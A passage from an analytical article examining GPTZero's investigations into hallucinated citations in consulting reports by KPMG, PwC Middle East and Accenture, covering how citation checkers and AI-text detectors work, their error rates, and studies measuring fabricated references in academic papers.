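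GPTZero had marked the claims about all four as unsupported. For the NHS, KPMG had cited news that Greater Manchester was leading the introduction of an AI tool to speed up lung cancer diagnosis. The project was real, but GPTZero found nothing there about AI agents or KPMG's broader claims. The source for Transport for London was a start-up's blog, and the source for Swiss Federal Railways was the railway's own page about combining different forms of transport.

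All four organisations that the Financial Times approached objected, but GPTZero had probably already flagged them, so their objections don't mean that every case study was wrong. GPTZero found support for some of the case studies, including KPMG's account of how the Dutch bank ING used AI agents.

The UBS case is the most useful of the four because GPTZero accepted its reference, one of five it accepted. KPMG cited a real FinTech Magazine article by its exact title, "How UBS Deploys Microsoft AI Platform in Global Operations", and got only the author wrong. The article does not describe AI agents, so checking only that each source existed would have missed one of the best-documented errors in the report.

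### PwC Middle East's four reports

The oldest of the PwC Middle East reports, *Agentic AI – The New Frontier in GenAI* (October 2024), introduces executives to AI agents. *Transforming governance* (2025) promotes a way for governments to collect and use citizens' opinions. *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem* is about protecting electric cars and their chargers from hackers. The most recent is probably *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape*, which cites an announcement of 26 November 2025. PwC produced it with Earthna, a sustainability centre in Qatar, and it covers electric and self-driving vehicles in the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab states.

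GPTZero counted four vibe citations across these reports, none of them in *Agentic AI*. *Transforming governance* had two, a supposed World Economic Forum report and a supposed MIT Technology Review article. Neither did much damage, because no footnote in the text leads to either and PwC could delete both without changing the text.

In the third vibe citation, PwC credited an article on a self-driving car crash to "Christoph, M & Schober, H." and dated it 2018. The title, journal and article number were right, but the real article has five other authors and appeared in 2019. The fourth citation was to the untraceable study of air quality in Riyadh.

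GPTZero presented three of the unsupported claims it found in each PwC report except *Transforming governance*, which it examined separately. The KPMG table covers every reference GPTZero could match, but the PwC examples include only unsupported claims, so they cannot show what share of PwC's claims had support.

The examples vary in seriousness. In the report on hackers, PwC explained that a policy called extended producer responsibility makes carmakers responsible for batteries at the end of their lives, but it cited a website about American packaging laws. The policy exists and governments apply it to batteries, so PwC only needed a different link. The same report states that around 60% of electric vehicle owners in the United States worry about the cybersecurity of their vehicles and charging systems. GPTZero found that figure in neither of the two sources PwC cited. Such a percentage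 must come from a survey, so it was invented if there was no survey.

PwC also cited sources that were real but weak. It described a JPMorgan project as a success story for AI agents, and its source was a teenager with 280 followers on the blogging site Medium, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *هلاوس الذكاء الاصطناعي تضرب «بي دبليو سي»* (2026). The project, which automated the review of commercial loan agreements and saved hundreds of thousands of hours of work, became public in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. PwC could have cited a newspaper or the bank instead, but the project would still have been older than the technology it was meant to illustrate, much like KPMG's press release from JR East.

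### Citizen Pulse

GPTZero's most serious finding concerns *Transforming governance*. In it, PwC promotes Citizen Pulse, which it describes as a framework for gathering citizens' views from many kinds of data, such as social media and the use of public services, as well as from surveys. On page 8, PwC wrote that four governments were already using it:

- In Denmark, public institutions were said to use Citizen Pulse data to improve digital services.
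- In Saudi Arabia, they were said to use it for reforms, with feedback from the government apps Tawakkalna and Absher.
- In the United States, PwC named the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration.
- In Australia, it named Service NSW and myGov, which give people access to state and federal services.

PwC's footnotes lead to the home pages of the Danish public services portal, the Saudi Vision 2030 programme and myGov, and to a 2022 press release from Qualtrics, an American survey software company. These pages are real, but GPTZero found no mention of Citizen Pulse on any of them. The Qualtrics release does not mention the two American agencies either. On page 13, PwC added that regions with Citizen Pulse systems had seen more reliable services and fewer complaints about utilities. It did not name the regions, give any figures or cite a source.

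GPTZero concluded from this that PwC Middle East appeared to have hallucinated "an entire product and business dealings with four separate nations". As a caveat, it noted that PwC's Australian firm had run surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, including one in New South Wales. If Citizen Pulse is just a survey, then something like it was in use in Australia. But GPTZero saw no link between those surveys and the framework in the report, and PwC has removed the survey's web page and final report.

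The charge that PwC hallucinated the product seems too strong. On the web page for its report *Citizen Pulse*, PwC presents the product as an approach that combines AI, live feedback and predictions, and lists staff whom interested governments can contact. A consulting firm may name a service before it has sold any, and consulting frameworks are often little more than a name and a diagram. But the claim that four governments were using it is either true or false.

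PwC might have meant "Citizen Pulse" more loosely. It wrote that American agencies improve services through Citizen Pulse using "platforms such as Qualtrics", which is another company's software. Elsewhere in the report, it used "the citizen pulse" in lower case for public opinion in general, which governments had long measured with surveys. On this reading, PwC claimed only that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia ask citizens what they think. That is true, but it gives no reason to adopt PwC's framework, since nearly every government asks citizens what they think without using it.

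Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the two meanings were confused, a mistake that either a language model or a hurried marketing team could have made. But a government official who read page 8 would reasonably have understood that four other governments were using what PwC was offering. UBS and the others denied KPMG's claims, but no government is known to have denied PwC's, so the evidence shows that the claim is unsupported rather than false. PwC could settle the matter by naming one contract. The American claim should be the easiest to check, because the federal government publishes most of its contracts.

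### Chinese chargers, Gulf executives and Riyadh's air

In *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape*, PwC wrote that China had the world's largest charging network for electric vehicles, "with almost 13m", citing the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2025 outlook. According to GPTZero, the IEA counted 3.58 million public charging points in China in 2024, so PwC's figure was more than three and a half times as high.

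GPTZero thinks that an AI tool misread a web page and confused chargers with electric cars, of which GPTZero says China has sold 13 million since 2010. That can't be quite right, because in the previous sentence PwC cites Reuters for Chinese sales of nearly 13 million in 2024 alone. Somebody may have repeated the number from that sentence, a mistake a person could make without AI.

PwC's number may have been correct. The IEA figure covers only public charging points, and most chargers are private, such as those at people's homes. China's National Energy Administration counted about 12.8 million public and private chargers at the end of 2024. If PwC took its number from there, it cited the wrong source for a correct figure, whereas GPTZero's finding reads as if the figure itself was wrong.

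In *Agentic AI*, PwC quoted its own survey of Middle Eastern chief executives on how much generative AI would affect their businesses. It could have cited the survey, but its footnote led to a VentureBeat article that does not mention it. GPTZero gives the figure as 73%, while press reports give 70%, including Al Bayan's and *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). GPTZero worked directly from the report, so PwC more likely printed 73%. The lower number may have come from PwC's worldwide survey of January 2024, in which 70% of chief executives expected generative AI to change their companies significantly.

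The missing Riyadh study is the only reference in the four reports that appears to be entirely invented. PwC's *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem* cites it, along with two other works, after a sentence stating that manufacturers are improving battery cooling because of the desert heat and that protecting the cooling systems from hackers is becoming more important. The supposed study is about electric cars and urban air quality, so it would not have supported this sentence even if it had existed.

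The other two works offer little support. One is a newspaper article about American fears over Chinese electric cars. The other is a real paper on electric vehicle security, but PwC named the wrong journal. The paper may be relevant to hacking in general, but nothing in its title suggests that it covers desert heat. Someone seems to have attached three references on roughly the right subject without checking what each one supported.

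### What PwC has changed

eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026) reproduces the statement in which PwC Middle East promised updated citations. PwC also said in it that it had quality controls for its research and expected all its people to follow them. The statement implies, without saying so, that someone had not followed them.

PwC has since changed at least one of the four. A revised version of *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape* credits the article on the crash to its five real authors. It also cites four other sources for a graphic on worldwide trends, in place of a statement by a German bus association. GPTZero had described that statement as apparently unrelated to the graphic. This was a little unfair, because one of the trends was a shortage of drivers in German public transport, but GPTZero also found that the statement did not support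 any of the graphic's claims.

PwC changed facts as well as citations. The original report stated that more than 90% of the Gulf states' population would live in cities by 2035. The revised version changes the date to 2050 but cites the same source. PwC also raised its forecast for the share of the world's population living in cities by 2050 from 68% to 70%. A reader who relied on the firm's statement would not expect either change, and the revised report does not appear to include a notice listing them.

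PwC has changed its number of charging points in China from "almost 13m" to "almost 3m", apparently without looking up the figure. The new number is also wrong. The IEA, which PwC still cites, gives 3.58 million public charging points, so PwC should have written "almost 3.6m" if it meant public ones. If it meant all charging points, the original number was much closer.

Another change weakened the sourcing. The original report stated in three places, over two pages, that human error causes about 90% of road accidents, and cited different sources each time. GPTZero's Paul Esau told the Financial Times that the claim was not fake but that no human would cite it in this way. PwC removed two of the sources, a law firm's website and a US Department of Transportation survey of what causes crashes, although the survey was the best source it had. In two of the three places, the report now cites only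 the article about the self-driving car, which, judging by its title, is a detailed explanation of a single crash.

It is unclear whether PwC has also revised the other three reports. *Transforming governance* most needs revision, and updating its citations will not be enough unless PwC can find a source showing a government using Citizen Pulse.

### Which faults a corrected reference would cure

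GPTZero expected KPMG's defenders to blame formatting for the errors, though the firm itself is not known to have done so. PwC's promise to update its citations amounts to much the same defence. One test of this defence is whether a claim would be sound with a perfect reference to the source that the firm seems to have used. The table applies this test to nine claims.

| Claim | Fault in the reference | Would a correct reference cure it? | What would remain |
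|---|---|---|---|
| Škoda's voice assistant uses ChatGPT (KPMG) | Wrong title and date | Yes | Nothing |
| Human error causes about 90% of accidents (PwC) | Wrong authors and year | Mostly | A weak source for a general statistic |
| Most Middle Eastern chief executives expect a large effect from AI (PwC) | Article does not mention the survey | Yes, if PwC cites the survey | Nothing, if the figure matches |
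| JR East uses AI agents (KPMG) | Wrong title; source dates from 2019 | No | No evidence, though the claim could be true |
| Verbund runs AI agents for households (KPMG) | Wrong title | No | Wrong company and wrong customers |
| UBS uses AI agents as KPMG described | Wrong author | No | UBS says the account is incorrect |
| Emirates' chatbot changes flights (KPMG) | No reference | No | Sara is a robot and cannot change flights |
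| Four governments use Citizen Pulse (PwC) | Real pages that do not mention it | No | No known evidence |
| Battery cooling needs better protection from hackers (PwC) | Study does not appear to exist | No | No evidence about cooling systems |

By a rough count, correcting the references in KPMG's report would have fully repaired 11 of the 33 claims that GPTZero could check. Twelve of the 33 had full support, but one of those already had an accurate reference. Another seven would have had partial support, and 14 would have had none. GPTZero could not resolve the references for 12 more claims. If every one of those references led to a good source, 24 of the 45 claims would have had full support, just over half.

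GPTZero was therefore fair to rate the formatting defence "partial support", the same rating it gave some of KPMG's sources. But its article obscures this by opening with the five accurate references. Most of the 40 bad references inconvenience readers but did not mislead anyone about UBS or Emirates. The 14 unsupported claims are the stronger criticism and should have come first.

KPMG's errors must have arisen while somebody was researching or writing the case studies, with or without AI, because in 14 of 33 cases the sources did not support the claims. If the errors had come from AI formatting at the end of the job, as Deloitte said of its faulty Australian references, staff would have written the case studies from sources they had read. The sources would then have supported the claims, and only the references would have been wrong.

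The formatting defence holds for PwC's citations of the article on the crash, the survey of chief executives and the packaging website used as a source on batteries. It does not hold for Citizen Pulse, where the web addresses worked but the claim was unsupported.

To repair such a report, a firm has to start from the claims instead of the footnotes. Somebody must look for each claim in its cited source and delete the sentence if neither that source nor any other supports it. At KPMG this would have meant cutting or rewriting many of the examples that made up most of one chapter, so withdrawing the report was a reasonable choice. PwC's revision shows what can happen when a firm starts from the footnotes. The sentence about Chinese chargers now cites a respectable source and gives a more modest number, but it still has the same basic fault.

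## How investigators tell AI errors from human ones

The figure of 13 million chargers in PwC's report could as easily have come from a person as from a language model, so GPTZero relies mainly on references. Anyone can compare a reference with the original work, and people and language models tend to get different parts of a reference wrong. This method is good at finding false references but much weaker at proving whether a person or a language model produced them.

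### How GPTZero checks a report

GPTZero starts by collecting consulting firms' public reports from the web with software. It had gathered more than 3,000 by the time of the EY case, according to *AI Hallucinations in Consulting Reports Are Now an Enterprise Due Diligence Crisis*, a Development Corporate blog post that relays a Sherwood News story.

A second program, the citation checker, searches the open web and academic databases for each work in a report's reference list. It compares the listed authors, title, place of publication and link with what it finds. Alex Cui, GPTZero's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that the checker flags a reference if it finds no match or only a partial one.

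A person then reviews the flagged references. This is harder for consulting reports than for academic papers because the firms shorten their references, often leaving out the author or web address, so the reviewer has to guess which page they meant. GPTZero says it applied a stricter definition of "hallucination" to KPMG for this reason. It was cautious with PwC's *Transforming governance*, calling only two of the 17 references fake. It could not verify, or could only loosely match, another seven. Three of those seem to be the same 2018 PwC report under different titles.

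Finally, GPTZero's staff compare some of the report's claims with their sources and run the text through an AI-text detector. The detector, a separate product, examines writing style and does not check whether the claims are true.

### Which mistakes GPTZero blames on AI

GPTZero defines a vibe citation as one that "likely resulted from the use of generative AI". It looks for references that combine parts of several real works, contain an invented part such as the author or journal, or alter a real title or list of authors, for example by guessing a first name from an initial. It excludes errors that a person could plausibly have made, such as spelling mistakes, dead links and missing page numbers.

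GPTZero illustrates the difference with a well-known article on AI:

| Part of the reference | Real | Flawed | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Y. LeCun, Y. Bengio, Geoff Hinton | Samuel LeCun Jackson |
| Title | Deep learning | Deep leaning | Deep learning |
| Journal | Nature, volume 521 | Nature, volume 521, issue 7553 | Science & Nature |
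| Pages | 436–444 | 436–444 | 23–45 |
| Year | 2015 | 2015 | 2021 |

Other cases are harder to classify. GPTZero counts a dropped author as a sign of AI in its definition, but in its second example it classes a reference with a missing author as merely flawed. It also counts invented web addresses but not dead ones, and an outsider often can't tell whether a page has disappeared or never existed.

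A more basic problem is that GPTZero's definition includes the cause of the error. An investigator can see that an author's name is false but not what produced it. If GPTZero calls a reference a vibe citation because language models often make that kind of mistake, the number of vibe citations cannot prove that a language model made them without separate evidence that people rarely make the same mistakes. Cui told Goldman that some references add five non-existent authors to a real paper, which "no human would reasonably" do. This argument is convincing for five invented co-authors but less so for a reworded title.

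GPTZero attributes many of PwC's errors to people. *Transforming governance* repeats a paragraph on pages 4 and 10, the report on hackers has no reference 5, and a title in the Gulf mobility report is missing a "w". GPTZero accepts that a citation manager, a program that stores and formats references, could have caused other faults, such as a repeated author or publisher. In *Agentic AI*, many references use the title stored in a web page's code instead of the one on the screen. GPTZero lists this as a sign of AI, but a browser saves the same stored title when someone bookmarks a page.

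### Why most of the checker's flags could be wrong

GPTZero says its checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. The company admits that the tool has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it can't verify online, but does not say how high.

Suppose that a batch of reports contains 1,000 citations, of which 20 are invented. The checker flags 99% of the invented ones and, to assume a rate, 5% of the 980 genuine ones:

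- correct flags: 0.99 × 20 = 19.8
- false alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- share of flags that are correct: 19.8 ÷ 68.8 ≈ 29%

Only about 20 of the 69 flags are right. If GPTZero published them all, it would wrongly accuse writers of inventing about 49 real works, perhaps old books or web pages since taken offline.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many citations are false. If 500 of the 1,000 citations were invented, the checker would flag 495 of them and 25 genuine ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. Its flags are therefore much more reliable for a report as bad as EY's than in a search through thousands of mostly sound reports.

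GPTZero also told Goldman that the tool was more than 99% accurate, which may be a different measure from catching 99 of 100 flawed citations. In the first example, the checker classifies only about 951 of the 1,000 citations correctly, or 95%. To reach 99%, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of genuine citations. Even at that rate, a third of its flags would be false alarms.

The manual check is therefore essential. In the KPMG case, the software marked most of the 45 references in red, but GPTZero's expert called only 16 of them hallucinations. The expert's review was not independent, because the expert works for GPTZero and had probably seen the software's results. But GPTZero published the closest match it found for each reference, so readers can check its labels and dispute them.

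### What a score of 84% means

GPTZero's detector gave *Transforming governance* an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated, whereas its 72% figure for EY's report estimates how much of the text AI wrote. The remaining 16% for *Transforming governance* covers both the chance that people wrote it unaided and the chance that it belongs in the detector's "Mixed" category.

Developers train a detector on passages they know came from people or from language models. It learns which word choices and sentence patterns distinguish the two, then scores new text by its resemblance to each. If the scores are well calibrated, about 84 of every 100 documents that score 84% will be entirely AI-generated. But that holds only for documents similar to the ones the developers tested, and a marketing report that several people have edited may be different.

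PwC's score rose to 100% when GPTZero left out the references and other material at the end. Leaving them out is reasonable because a reference list is not ordinary prose, but the score then depends on which pages someone chooses to test. The 100% must also be rounded, because no detector can be certain.

In 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek tested two AI detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 university application essays from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the essays as likely AI-written, in some cases with near-total confidence.

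Detectors have changed since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They found that only Pangram, a competitor of GPTZero, could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. In 2026, GPTZero reported that it had overtaken Pangram, 99.5% to 99.1%, on what it calls the Chicago Booth benchmark, named after the university's business school. That is a difference of four passages in 1,000, in a comparison GPTZero published itself. A good benchmark score also doesn't show how well a detector handles consulting reports.

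At Bloomberg's rates, a detector run on 3,000 human-written reports would wrongly flag 30 to 60 of them. GPTZero avoided much of this problem by presenting detector scores for reports that its citation checker had already picked out. A false alarm on any one of those reports would be unlikely, so the 84% score is reasonable evidence that AI helped write PwC's prose.

An AI detector's result is poor evidence of how the errors got in. A detector might flag a report that a consultant researched and wrote, then asked a chatbot to polish. According to University of Kentucky CELT, a centre that advises the university's teachers, detectors are said to recognise text that AI has altered as well as text it has generated. But if a consultant wrote every sentence and asked a chatbot only for the references, the detector would find nothing unusual. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman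 that about half of the NeurIPS papers with hallucinated citations were probably AI-generated or had made heavy use of AI, so a detector would have given little warning about the other half.

GPTZero says its PwC investigation again found a correlation between false citations, high detector scores and fabricated claims. The four reports were chosen for their suspicious citations, so they cannot establish a correlation. GPTZero would also have to test reports with sound citations and show that they scored lower.

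### GPTZero's interest and what the Financial Times checked

GPTZero, founded in January 2023, sells both the checker and the detector, and raised US$10 million in 2024. It ends its articles on KPMG and PwC by inviting readers to try the checker. It also advertised that the checker would have saved about $5,000 per citation in Deloitte's Australian report. That figure may come from dividing Deloitte's refund by the 19 references that GPTZero called hallucinated, which gives about A$5,100, but the refund was not calculated per error.

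Investigations can also bring GPTZero customers directly. After it found 50 hallucinated citations in papers submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference, the organisers hired it to check future submissions. ITWeb Brainstorm reported that GPTZero has also called vibe citing "already endemic" among major firms, a claim that helps the company sell its checking services.

This gives GPTZero a reason to find many errors, blame AI for them and publish the worst reports it finds. But a false accusation against a large firm would damage GPTZero's business, and readers can check most of its evidence. Its claim that the investigations "have proven the accuracy" of its tools is harder to defend, because measuring a detector's accuracy requires texts whose authorship is known, and EY, KPMG and PwC have not explained how they wrote theirs.

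The Financial Times checked some of the errors independently. It obtained the denials of KPMG's claims from UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. It also read the apparent source for the NHS claim and confirmed that the source did not mention AI agents predicting readmissions or sorting patients by urgency.

The four organisations' denials establish that KPMG was wrong about them, but the organisations could not know how KPMG had written its report. The Financial Times wrote cautiously that the case studies "appear to have been based on AI hallucinations". eWeek says the newspaper also verified the PwC findings, but this does not confirm that AI caused the errors.

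### Ranking the evidence of AI use

A piece of evidence is useful if it is much more likely to turn up when AI caused the errors than when it did not. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if AI) ÷ P(evidence if no AI)

Suppose the odds that AI caused the errors are even to begin with, and an invented work is 20 times as likely to appear if AI caused them than if a person did. Finding an invented work then raises the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If a reworded title is only three times as likely, finding one instead raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. These ratios are hypothetical, since nobody has measured them for consulting reports.

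The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about the cause of the errors.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm's admission | AI produced the errors the firm attributes to it | Whether the firm used AI elsewhere in the report |
| 2 | "utm_source=chatgpt.com" in a link | ChatGPT supplied the link | Who wrote the sentence, and whether anyone read the page |
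| 3 | An invented work | Nobody read the cited work | Whether AI invented it or someone copied it from elsewhere |
| 4 | A reworded title | Nobody copied the title exactly from the source | Whether a person or software reworded it |
| 5 | A high detector score | The prose resembles AI writing | Where the references and facts came from |

A firm's admission is the best evidence that an error came from AI, because the firm can question its staff and examine their files. But the firm also has a reason to admit as little as possible, and Deloitte Canada's statement to Fortune (2025) was vague.

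A tag in a link is almost as good as evidence, but it proves only where the link came from. A tagged link is not in itself a false reference, although Constantin mentions PwC's in the same sentence as its "fake footnotes and made-up sources". A missing tag proves very little, because anyone can delete one.

An invented work with a full set of plausible details is strong evidence of AI, unless somebody had already cited it elsewhere. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher whose name Deloitte Canada put on a non-existent paper, said the firm might be using AI "pretty heavily". The false citation makes it likely that the firm used some AI, but doesn't show how much.

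Reworded titles are weaker evidence of AI use. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that a dental journal had cited him, but did not recognise the cited work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. A language model could have altered the title, but so could an author citing from memory.

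Many reworded titles in one report are stronger evidence of AI use than a single one, but they may share a cause. GPTZero calls 40 of the 45 titles in KPMG's report fake. One employee who wrote short descriptions instead of copying titles could have produced all 40. GPTZero argues that a person would not do this so consistently, but someone following a bad template might. Tripling the odds of AI use for each title would make it nearly certain, but would overstate the evidence by treating the titles as independent.

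The detector score comes last because investigators are trying to find out what caused the errors. If they only wanted to know whether AI was used in writing the text, a good detector's score would be more useful than a single reworded title.

### Accenture's 31 flagged citations

In November 2026, GPTZero said it had found 31 hallucinated citations in three papers by Accenture, a large consulting firm outside the Big Four. Accenture discussed only one of the papers and denied that there was any evidence of AI hallucinations in it.

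| Paper | Publisher | Flagged | Total citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy paper on AI in African agriculture (2025) | Accenture's African arm and IE University in Spain | 15 | 89 | 17% |
| *ContextEcho* (2026) | Accenture researchers, on the preprint server arXiv | 7 | 102 | 7% |
| *Authenticity Debt* (2026) | Accenture researchers, on arXiv | 9 | 54 | 17% |

Only the agriculture paper was an official Accenture publication. On the other two, the researchers listed Accenture as their employer, a difference GPTZero acknowledges. Some of the 31 citations refer to real works but give a wrong title, author or date. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) explains that not all 31 have been proven to be invented, which contradicts its own headline.

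The errors in the agriculture paper went beyond formatting. It claimed that Colombia and Ecuador were detecting a crop disease, cocoa swollen shoot, with 99.1% accuracy thanks to AI, but GPTZero said the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. The disease mainly affects West Africa, so a specialist would probably have questioned the claim without opening the source. Some of the paper's case studies also did not seem to exist, according to Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story.

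GPTZero's co-founder said the great majority of the errors fitted the pattern of AI hallucinations. Accenture told the Financial Times that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations. It declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion but promised to correct and republish the paper. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and data. Accenture is not known to have responded about the other two papers.

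Accenture's explanation is possible. In May 2026, before this case, the computer scientist Toby Murray warned that reviewers were already treating small reference errors as possible hallucinations when the cause was unclear. He noted that citation tools without a language model, such as Google Scholar, also make mistakes. Such mistakes could explain a wrong date or a missing author, but they are unlikely to explain a case study that does not exist. According to Sina, Accenture encourages its staff to use AI and considers this when deciding promotions. That makes AI use more likely in general, but it is not evidence about this paper in particular.

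By the ranking above, the public evidence against Accenture is moderate. The firm has not admitted using AI, and the press has not reported a ChatGPT tag. The strongest evidence is the works and case studies that seem not to exist. The altered titles and author names are weaker evidence. AI probably contributed to the agriculture paper, but outsiders cannot prove it, and GPTZero acknowledges that its detection tools do not provide definitive proof. The case is weakest for *ContextEcho*, which has the lowest share of flagged citations.

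Accenture's statement that it found "no evidence" of AI means little unless the firm says where it looked. It could do much more to settle the matter by checking saved drafts to see when each false reference appeared, asking the authors where they found it, and searching the records of any chatbots they used at work. If an author's notes from before anyone used AI on the paper contained the same wrong titles, Accenture would have good support for its claim of human error. If the references first appeared in a chatbot's answer, GPTZero would be right about the cause, and the human error would have been failing to check them.

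## How common such errors are in professional work

The three Accenture papers add to the known cases, but a list of cases can't show how often consultants publish false references, and no reliable rate seems to exist. The closest measurements come from academic papers, where false references are rare but have multiplied since 2023, and from courts, where the number of known cases seems to have started falling in 2026.

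### What the known cases leave out

Most of the known cases were found because somebody looked for errors or happened to recognise a name. GPTZero has not said how many of its 3,000-odd consulting reports it has checked, or how many passed. It has published findings on six reports by EY, KPMG and PwC. Six out of 3,000 is 0.2%, which would be a fair estimate of the error rate only if GPTZero had checked all 3,000 and published every bad result.

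Investigators caught all four firms, which sounds like evidence of a high rate. But a firm that publishes a great deal will probably produce at least one bad report even if very few of its reports are bad. Suppose that each firm publishes 1,000 reports and that one report in 500 contains a false reference. The chance that a given firm has at least one bad report is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

and the chance that all four firms do is about 56%. If one report in 100 is bad, it is almost certain that all four do. The known cases therefore fit a low rate about as well as a high one.

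The available evidence doesn't cover confidential client reports. They may contain fewer errors than marketing reports, because a client who has paid for a report is likely to read it closely. They may also contain more, because no outsider can run them through a citation checker. The Deloitte cases don't show which is true, because the governments that bought those reports published them.

### What a fair estimate would need

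A researcher could list every report the four firms published in 2025 and check a random sample. If 5% of 200 sampled reports contained a false reference, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether such errors are occasional or routine.

The researcher would also need a sample of reports from before ChatGPT, to test the sceptics' view that people already made such errors. Old reports contain more dead links, so the researcher would have to look for archived copies of the pages. Otherwise, counting dead links as errors would overstate the human error rate and hide some of the effect of AI.

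Software could do the first check, but people would have to do the rest. In one search for *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers about teaching computing, the researchers started with 904 references that their software had not matched to a known publication. A second database had no match for 239 of them. Even then, the researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and some of its details were verifiably false.

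Only the firms, their clients or a regulator could sample confidential work. A government department, for instance, could sample the consulting reports it has bought over the past few years.

### False references in academic papers

The figure journalists quote most often comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) in the medical journal The Lancet. They scanned about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, and checked the 97.1 million references that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Their software compared each reference with the record for its identifier, and a language model screened out harmless differences such as shortened titles. The researchers counted a remaining mismatch as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four databases.

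The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose more than twelvefold, from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Because some papers contained several, the share of papers with at least one was lower, at one in 277 (36 per 10,000) in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Raconteur confused the two measures when it reported that 56.9 of every 10,000 papers contained fabricated references. Like many of KPMG's errors, this claim has a genuine source that does not support it, and a hurried journalist could easily make the mistake without AI.

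The papers had about 39 checked references each, so 56.9 false references per 10,000 papers is roughly one in every 7,000 references.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with a different method. The researchers looked up the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). Some titles had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022. The researchers used that rate as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

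Their well-known total of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 is an estimate, because the data stopped in August and the researchers assumed that the trend would continue to December. The method can't identify which references are false, only show that more are unmatched than before. But it includes a human baseline, which the consulting cases lack.

Both teams studied PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues found a rate there about 20 times that of the Lancet audit for late 2025. The Lancet team excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. They also found that 91% of the references their software flagged as fabricated really were, but did not measure how many fabrications it missed. The higher estimate may include real works whose titles AI had reworded beyond recognition. The true rate probably lies between the two.

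Naddaf and Quill, journalists at Nature, produced the closest equivalent to the random sample that consulting lacks. Working with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checks, they randomly selected more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is a minimum of about 1.6% of the sample, because a few hundred other publications carried some risk but were not checked by hand. There was no equivalent sample from before 2023, although Grounded AI said that the errors differed in kind from those it used to see.

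Fabricated references are more common in computer science, where researchers use AI heavily. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language technology conferences and found nearly 300 with a hallucinated reference. According to Naddaf and Quill, the share of papers with such references rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

The result also depends on who is counting. GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers (1.1%) that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). Mark Russinovich and two colleagues checked 2025 papers from NeurIPS and a security conference and found at least two likely fabrications in about one paper in 20, according to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026). Their rate was more than four times GPTZero's, despite this stricter standard.

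| Source | Papers examined | Share of papers affected | Share of references that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lancet audit | PubMed Central, early 2026 | 0.36% | About 0.014% |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | No single figure | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SSRN, August 2025 | No single figure | 1.91% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% | Not measured |
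| *HALLMARK*, citing GPTZero | NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% | Not given |

A small share of references can mean a much larger share of papers. The arXiv papers had about 30 references each. If 0.39% of references were false and they were scattered at random, the share of papers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0039)³⁰ ≈ 11%

In practice false references cluster, so fewer papers are affected than this. But most affected papers have only one or two false references. In the Lancet audit, this was true of 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. EY's report, in which GPTZero judged 16 of 27 references to be hallucinated, would be extreme even among these papers. If consultants make errors in the same pattern, there are probably many reports with one or two false references that nobody has exposed.

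None of these percentages can be applied directly to the Big Four. SSRN looks like the closest match, because its working papers cover business, law and policy and appear without peer review. But consultants mostly cite press releases, news articles and company web pages, and both large studies excluded most such sources. Zhao and colleagues argue that errors are probably more common in government reports and company documents than in science, which has better indexes and more reviewers. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

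### False citations in court

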